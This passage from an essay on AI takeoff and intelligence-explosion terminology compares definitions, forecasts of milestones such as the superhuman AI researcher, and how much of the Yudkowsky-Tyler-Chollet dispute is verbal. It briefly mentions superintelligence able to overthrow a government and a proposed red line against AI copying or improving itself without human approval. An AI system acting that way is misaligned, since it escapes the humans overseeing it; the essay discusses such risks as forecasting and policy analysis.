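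This is fast by everyday standards. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, and doubling in four years would require about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate. The takeoff would still count as slow if output then doubled in a single year. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, explains that the slow takeoff Christiano predicts ends in hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a definite date. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely".

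A "slow" takeoff is also not necessarily a late one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI development. Anyone who knew only that he had predicted a slow takeoff would have guessed a much lower chance.

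In September 2024, the LessWrong user Raemon admitted in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* to having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano meant a smooth takeoff, which Raemon weakly expected to finish sooner because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. Raemon thought the term had wasted a great deal of time on LessWrong, predicted that it would lead policymakers to confuse a smooth takeoff with a distant one, and offered to bet money on real-world consequences. Raemon preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp". One reader welcomed the complaint but had taken "faster" to refer to the slope of the curve, and then realised that Raemon meant something different by it.

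Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains the same paradox with two graphs. The gradual curve is higher than the sudden one at every point, so in that sense the "slow" takeoff is always ahead. Davidson avoided the problem by measuring takeoff as the number of years between AI that could automate 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could automate all of them.

Christiano's definition also fails to separate smooth takeoffs from sudden ones. In the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, one participant treats world output as the sum of what people and AI produce. If human output grows by 3 per cent a year and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output almost equals human output. Total output has grown 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, total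 output grows only 1.7-fold over the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. Yet both curves are smooth, and AI output grows at a constant rate in each.

Using world output to date the arrival of advanced AI causes similar trouble. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* criticises two such definitions. One, from Cotra, is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The other is the first year in which world output doubles. Cotra's definition depends on what AI could do, so AI might meet it well before economists noticed faster growth.

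Altman is probably the most public user of "slow takeoff", and even sympathetic readers have had to guess what he means by it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the best case for his strategy, and adds the word "continuous" as a likely reading of what he meant. It also argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is *more* likely if advanced AI arrives soon, which makes no sense to anyone who takes "slow" to mean "far off".

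So unclear terms have misled people about timing, including people who follow the subject closely. It is harder to tell how often this has happened, because the evidence consists of complaints, and Raemon named no policymaker who had made the mistake.

### Researchers who shared a definition

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Field and colleagues found seven by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, so the group probably knew the debate better than most AI researchers do.

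The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion isn't quite consistent. In this definition, each round of AI building AI is "faster and better than the last time", which would make growth faster than exponential, but the stated result is exponential growth. In the list of interview questions, the result is instead "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Field and colleagues evidently did not think the difference mattered, and for their purposes it may not have.

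One participant, a scientist at a frontier company, came close to the four-step argument. This person disliked the "all or nothing view" that AI improving AI is "not happening today" but will one day be made to work, and thought the change was much more gradual. Another scientist at a frontier company defended the word "singularity", comparing it to an event horizon, and believed in a "bootstrapping level" at which models can reliably judge their own answers and human time no longer limits research. The two disagree about whether such a level exists, as well as about the word.

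On the whole, though, the study counts against the argument. Participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, and only two disliked the first term. They still disagreed widely about when an explosion would come and how fast it would be. The similar usage is unsurprising, since the interviewers had supplied a definition, and it doesn't show how the same people talk among themselves. But the disagreement is stronger evidence because it remained even with a shared definition.

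Their reasons were also about AI rather than the meaning of terms. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. A PhD student doubted that AI could learn to recognise ideas that change a field, since experts with decades of experience struggle to do so.

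One lab researcher forecast AI progress without using the disputed terms. This participant reasoned that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, so AI needed perhaps another five doublings to handle 40-hour tasks, and "you can put it on a calendar". Five doublings from September 2025 would end in May 2027. The forecast may turn out wrong, but people can check it without agreeing on what an explosion is.

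### Forecasts of the same milestone

The forecasts of November 2026 are a better test, because most of them name a milestone. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, use the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). SAR arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains his forecasts of similar milestones in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil, and summarised their positions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

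| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
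| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

A careless comparison of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts exaggerates their disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median is 2040, but these dates, 13 years apart, are for different events. Erdil's is for full automation, which on an ordinary reading includes physical work, and AI could outthink every expert long before robots could do all physical work. When Patel compares them on the same outcome and deadline, their probabilities are about 20 per cent and more than 50 per cent. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought the difference in probability was not huge, and that either figure was high enough for society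 to need a serious plan.

That counts in the argument's favour, but much disagreement remains, because odds of one to four are far from better than evens. Patel's wording includes the phrase "intelligence explosion", so the two men might conceivably be picturing different processes, but the result and the date are the same for both.

Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project also disagree about the SAR, though less sharply, and here both use the project's own milestone. Writers can still use precise terms inconsistently. In the same post, Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" both for systems that can automate AI research and for systems that can do every digital task. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI in two ways, as AI that beats top experts and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The second is easier to reach, since most office workers are not top experts. If progress is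 as fast as they expect, these inconsistencies would probably shift a date by months.

The best evidence against the argument comes from the AI Futures Project, where one team uses several methods to forecast the same milestone, the SAR. Extrapolating the improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When the team feeds METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration into its full model, the median is February 2027. These forecasts are more than a year apart, and differences in vocabulary cannot explain the gap.

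New evidence also changes the forecast dates for the same milestone. In August Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the SAR soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, mostly because of METR's report. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for a third milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

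The usual way to date that milestone was to extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust this method. First, forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend upwards, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". Second, nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second problem is partly one of definition, but solving it also requires finding out how performance on tests relates to performance at work.

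A precise milestone can make a disagreement clearer. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticised the prediction as too vague to check, restated it as a testable milestone, and gave that milestone about a 6 per cent chance.

Milestones do end the bad habit of describing a person's whole outlook as "short" or "long" timelines. In the forum discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later, so neither "shorter" nor "longer" alone describes that person's timelines relative to Lifland's.

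### Public debate and rules

Unclear terms explain little of the spread in dates among forecasters who specify which milestone they are predicting. These forecasters have mostly adapted to the problem already. AISafety.info notes that the alignment community has largely stopped using "singularity" because people used it inconsistently. But Altman still announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.

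Outside that circle the argument is stronger, because people often compare dates without saying what the dates are for. It is rarely clear, for example, which event a "2027" in a headline refers to. Mowshowitz lists six events that people try to date, including the first AI system with some particular ability, the first physical effects, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. Years could separate the first of these from the last, and some may never happen.

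The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is now causing similar confusion. Salvaggio, writing for a general audience, connects it to AI's growing ability to produce code without supervision, and cites the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. A reader could reasonably conclude that RSI has mostly arrived. Someone using the stricter definition in Anthropic's own essay would say it hasn't begun, though the two could agree on all the facts.

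Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the public argument more usefully into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. A sceptic who thinks AI will automate research over twenty years accepts the direction of the first claim but rejects its speed. If that sceptic is asked only whether an intelligence explosion is coming, either yes or no will be misleading.

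Vague terms do the most practical harm in rules. Field and colleagues asked their participants about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or companies. AI scientists meeting in Beijing had proposed one such limit, that "no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Field and colleagues report that on a loose definition of self-improvement, even a compiler optimising code might qualify. Tyler counted compilers as part of the explosion, and on that definition programmers crossed this red line decades ago.

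A precise rule has the opposite fault. One forecaster told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. For example, a government could forbid AI that completes 40-hour tasks and test for that ability. But a company's models might complete such tasks without making its research much faster, or its research might accelerate uncontrollably while the models still couldn't complete them. Another participant expected that AI might reach a fixed threshold and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

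Almost all the participants favoured transparency, whatever they thought of red lines, and some wanted companies to report how much of their research they had automated. A reporting rule also needs definitions, but only of things a company can count, and governments can start collecting the figures before anyone settles when an intelligence explosion begins.

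## How much of the dispute is only about words

In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a post about why he and Hanson disagreed over self-improving AI. In the comments, a reader asked Tyler, "aren't we arguing semantics?" The reader thought the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind would be a new event in evolutionary history, whatever anyone called the history before it. Tyler answered that the issue was how best to view such an event.

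Tyler thought intelligence had already been influencing its own evolution for hundreds of millions of years, since animals chose their mates intelligently. But animals had no quick way to pass on what they learned. Learning could influence genes only through the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection slowly favours genes that make a useful habit easier to acquire. Human culture removed this delay because people could add their improvements to it directly. Tyler considered this the biggest change of all, and expected the foreseeable future to consist mostly of its consequences.

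The remark on how best to view the event is about how to describe it, but the expectation about the future is a forecast that could be wrong.

### Banning the word

In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He uses an example from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel circles the trunk, always facing him from the other side. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

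Many words have no clear definition, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't need one. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it on which they still disagree. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet will probably find nothing else about Pluto to disagree on once they stop using "planet". But people who argue about whether someone is a murderer may still disagree about whether that person stabbed anyone. As a rough check, the remaining disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original sentence.

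Yudkowsky had recommended much the same thing in a 2008 blog post, *Taboo Your Words*. The name comes from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word, such as "baseball", without saying related words like "bat" or "pitch". In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. They stop once one has to say "acoustic vibrations" and the other "auditory experiences" instead of "sound". LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* also bans synonyms, which for "intelligence explosion" would include "singularity" and "takeoff".

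Banning a word can also expose disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether AI would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes. But if they had to describe what they expected to see, without using words like "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected quite different things.

Chalmers lets people replace a word like "freedom" with "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", one for each meaning, while Yudkowsky warns against inventing new words and asks for observations and mechanisms instead. Yudkowsky's stricter rule suits this dispute better because people have already tried replacing "explosion" with "takeoff", and then argued about what "slow takeoff" meant.

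### Why is fire hot?

In 2013, Yudkowsky warned that any definition he gave of "intelligence" would be part of his theory of the intelligence explosion. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot and being told to define fire first. If they define it as the release of phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off, they build a false theory into the question. They would do better to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks.

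For intelligence, he similarly points at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which plays chess, prices bonds and worked out gravity. He also has a more formal definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", which roughly means being good at reaching goals in many fields without wasting computation. But he devised it for other work and thought it might not suit this question, because nothing in the historical record matches it well.

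The proof that self-improvement must be slow relies on a bad definition of improvement. Under Mahoney's definition, an isolated AI improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it, rises. A million zeros have low complexity because a tiny program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. If an AI runs without randomness or outside input, anyone can recreate it after t steps from just the original program and the number t. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so the complexity can't rise by much more than that. At a billion steps a second for a billion years, t is about 3 × 10²⁵ and the rise is about 85 bits, roughly enough to store eleven letters.

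The proof is sound, but it has almost no bearing on what an AI can do. If AlphaGo Zero's random numbers came from an ordinary generator, which is a short program, its complexity hardly rose while it taught itself Go, so by this definition it hardly improved. Yudkowsky also mentions a definition from Selmer Bringsjord, under which a machine improves itself only if it becomes able to solve problems that no ordinary computer can. Under that definition, an AI could invent any number of new technologies without counting as improved.

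Tyler's definition places the start of the explosion hundreds of millions of years ago, while Good's places it after the first ultraintelligent machine. Neither definition affects how smooth the next ten years will be or how likely such a machine is.

### Natural joints

Tyler and Yudkowsky both want a definition that carves nature at its joints. MIT's *Carving Nature at Its Joints* traces the phrase to Plato, who wanted to divide things into classes "where the natural joints are" and not break the parts as a bad carver does.

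This requires the members of a class to share more than the feature used to pick them out. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* gives the example of "fish", which once included dolphins because sailors wanted a word for the finned creatures they saw in the sea. Chalmers has a similar example from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator insists that a whale is a fish while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and a biologist may agree about every organ in the whale, but the biologist's class is better for predicting what nobody has checked yet, such as how a newly discovered whale feeds its young. A sailor who only wants to know what is swimming past the ship may prefer the older class. Chalmers suspects that most disputed philosophical terms likewise have several useful concepts near them and no single correct one.

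Yudkowsky also judges definitions by how well they predict, in this case what will happen when something intelligent tries to make itself more intelligent. That standard could favour either side. Tyler argued in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody can properly understand the explosion without considering its roots in the present. If the record of people working with compilers and chip-design software correctly predicts how fully automated research will go, both kinds of work belong in one class, and Tyler is right that a line between them divides a natural category. If that record is badly misleading, the line belongs at automation.

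Tyler's 2008 answer to the reader partly supports Yudkowsky. Tyler put the biggest break at human culture because people could write improvements directly into it. They can't do that to brains, which Yudkowsky compares to masses of undocumented code running on "tiny noisy filaments". By Tyler's standard, the first minds that anyone can rewrite directly should mark another break. Tyler could reply that people have been able to rewrite programs since the first computers, but those programs were not yet doing the research.

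### Four positions without the word

| Whose position | With the word | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler | The intelligence explosion is happening now | People and machines together are getting more capable exponentially, because each gain helps with the next |
| Yudkowsky | It has yet to happen | AI that can redesign minds could improve far faster than people and their tools ever have |
| Chollet | It isn't happening and won't | People and tools do improve each other, but at a steady pace that AI won't change much |
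| Evans and colleagues | It is already here | People and AI agents are forming groups that can think in ways no member can, and better groups will bring most of the future gains |

Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree little about the present, apart from whether to call it an intelligence explosion. They agree that people need computers to design computers, and that no machine had surpassed people at everything when they wrote. Yudkowsky also describes past economic growth as roughly exponential. They do disagree about whether progress will jump once people are no longer involved in the design, and Tyler's answer was "Probably not".

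By Chalmers's check, the dispute between Yudkowsky and Tyler is partly verbal. If both came to expect a jump, Tyler would have a good reason to give it its own name, and the two might agree that the intelligence explosion is still to come. If both came to expect no jump, Yudkowsky would conclude that there will be no intelligence explosion, while Tyler, who defines an explosion as exponential growth from a chain reaction, would still say that one is going on now. They would contradict each other even though they agreed about everything that has happened or will happen, so evidence about AI cannot settle the verbal part of their dispute.

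Banning the word makes much less difference to Tyler and Chollet, who already agree that civilisation improves itself. They disagree about how fast it does so and whether the work is getting harder. Tyler thought the physical limits were still far off and technology was advancing "as though some rats have found a large pile of grain". Chollet thinks friction already uses up the gains. They would also have to ban "linear" and "exponential", which depend on the scale, and instead forecast particular results, such as the cost of reading a genome in 2035.

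Tyler uses nearly the same sentence as Evans and colleagues but means something different by it. If growth turned out to be linear, Tyler would have to withdraw his claim, while Evans and colleagues could keep theirs, since it doesn't specify a rate. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence partly because they understand it differently.

Evans and colleagues are also closer to Yudkowsky than they appear. They reject the idea of one giant mind, but Yudkowsky explains in a footnote that he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The remaining disagreement is about where the gains will come from.

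Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. That seems right for the question of when the explosion "really" began. Ord's terminology makes that question unnecessary. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for every self-improvement loop, from those in which people do almost all the work to those in which AI does all of it, including loops that fizzle out. Whether growth is explosive is then a separate question. GovAI's paper likewise accepts that better chips have long helped people design better chips, and suggests that the share of the work AI does may be new.

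Words still matter when a decision depends on them. Chalmers points out that whether people count an act as torture can make a grave practical difference. The GovAI paper warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Under Tyler's definition, the explosion began hundreds of millions of years ago, so the warning would come far too late.

### Will progress jump when people leave the loop?

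Tyler and Yudkowsky could settle this with records of how long research projects spend waiting for people. In an invented example, machines do their part instantly, so the speed of research depends only on the work left for people. The human share halves every year in one version and falls by ten percentage points a year in the other.

| Year | Human share, halving | Speed | Human share, falling by 10 points | Speed |
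|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 25% | 4 times | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8 times | 30% | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 6.3% | 16 times | 20% | 5 times |
| 4 | 3.1% | 32 times | 10% | 10 times |
| 5 | 1.6% | 64 times | 0% | As fast as the machines allow |

If the share of research tasks done by humans halves each year, progress becomes extremely fast but no year stands out. Tyler expected this when he imagined people reviewing the machines' code less and less often. If the share falls by a fixed amount each year, research speeds up modestly for four years and then jumps when the last human task is automated, as Yudkowsky would predict. Companies could start recording the share now, well before it nears zero.

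Chollet would expect people's share to shrink without much effect, because research would still have to wait for something else. The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. According to GovAI, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough to show what will work in large models, this obstacle mostly disappears. AI companies could check how often the method that works best in a small model also works best in a large one.

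So far the evidence fits Tyler slightly better. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed while people were still involved in all the measured work, so at least some of the acceleration came before full automation. That doesn't rule out a later jump. According to the GovAI paper, the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but the newest systems are probably getting close.

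### Does a machine improve, or a civilisation?

The cleanest experiment would be to cut one AI project off from the world, leaving it with its existing chips and everything published so far, and see how long it kept improving. If it kept up with everyone else for years, the machine itself would deserve the credit. If it soon fell behind for lack of other people's ideas and tools, Tyler would be right to credit the whole civilisation. No company will volunteer, because it would risk losing its lead.

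GovAI's paper cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. That lag should lengthen if the leading developer's own AI is doing the important work and the developer keeps the results secret. A lag that stayed short would suggest that no developer can get far ahead of the others. It wouldn't prove that the leader needs the others, because followers can catch up by copying.

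The lag has to be measured in months rather than ability. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. At today's pace, four months is a third of a year's progress. If progress were ten times as fast, the same four months would equal more than three years of today's progress.

A different experiment would test the claim that better groups matter more than better minds. Evans and colleagues note that today's reasoning models produce a single conversation, like a town hall transcript, whereas effective human groups have hierarchy, specialists and a division of labour. Researchers could take copies of one fixed model and vary only how they are organised. The results would support Evans and colleagues if good organisation improved performance as much as the next generation of the model does, and Yudkowsky if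 it helped little and a single newer model still beat the best team of older ones.

### Is past growth a guide?

A forecast depends largely on which part of the past it extends. The simplest method, continuing a trend over calendar time, has recently done badly. By November 2026, METR's time horizon was up to four times as long as a projection from March 2025 using the old seven-month doubling time. Changes in METR's tasks and gains from reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap, so it does not yet show that Yudkowsky was right.

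Extrapolating instead from the relation between progress and the number of people working on it gives a very different forecast. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. This seems to support an explosion, since people can copy AI researchers far faster than they can raise children.

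Recent history seems to suggest the opposite, since good ideas have been getting harder to find. But according to GovAI's paper, the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow about a hundredfold, and an automated workforce might grow that much in months or years. In the economist Charles Jones's model, which Ord also describes, long-run progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A hundredfold increase means a doubling every ten and a half years if it takes 70 years, and every 3.6 months if it takes two. In this model, the two-year increase would therefore make progress roughly 35 times as fast if nothing else held it back.

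So even someone who trusts the past can expect a sharp break, provided they extend the relation between researchers and progress instead of the trend over time. This leaves less of a gap between Tyler and Yudkowsky than their remarks about history suggest. To tell who is right, researchers would have to compare the growth of all research labour, human and AI, with the growth of progress:

- If progress speeds up about as much as Jones's relation predicts, the past is a good guide, and Tyler is right to see one continuous process.
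- If it speeds up much more, better minds are adding something that greater numbers never did, which is Yudkowsky's view.
- If it hardly speeds up at all, Chollet's bottlenecks are holding it back.

Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison yet. The GovAI paper recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would supply much of the missing data.
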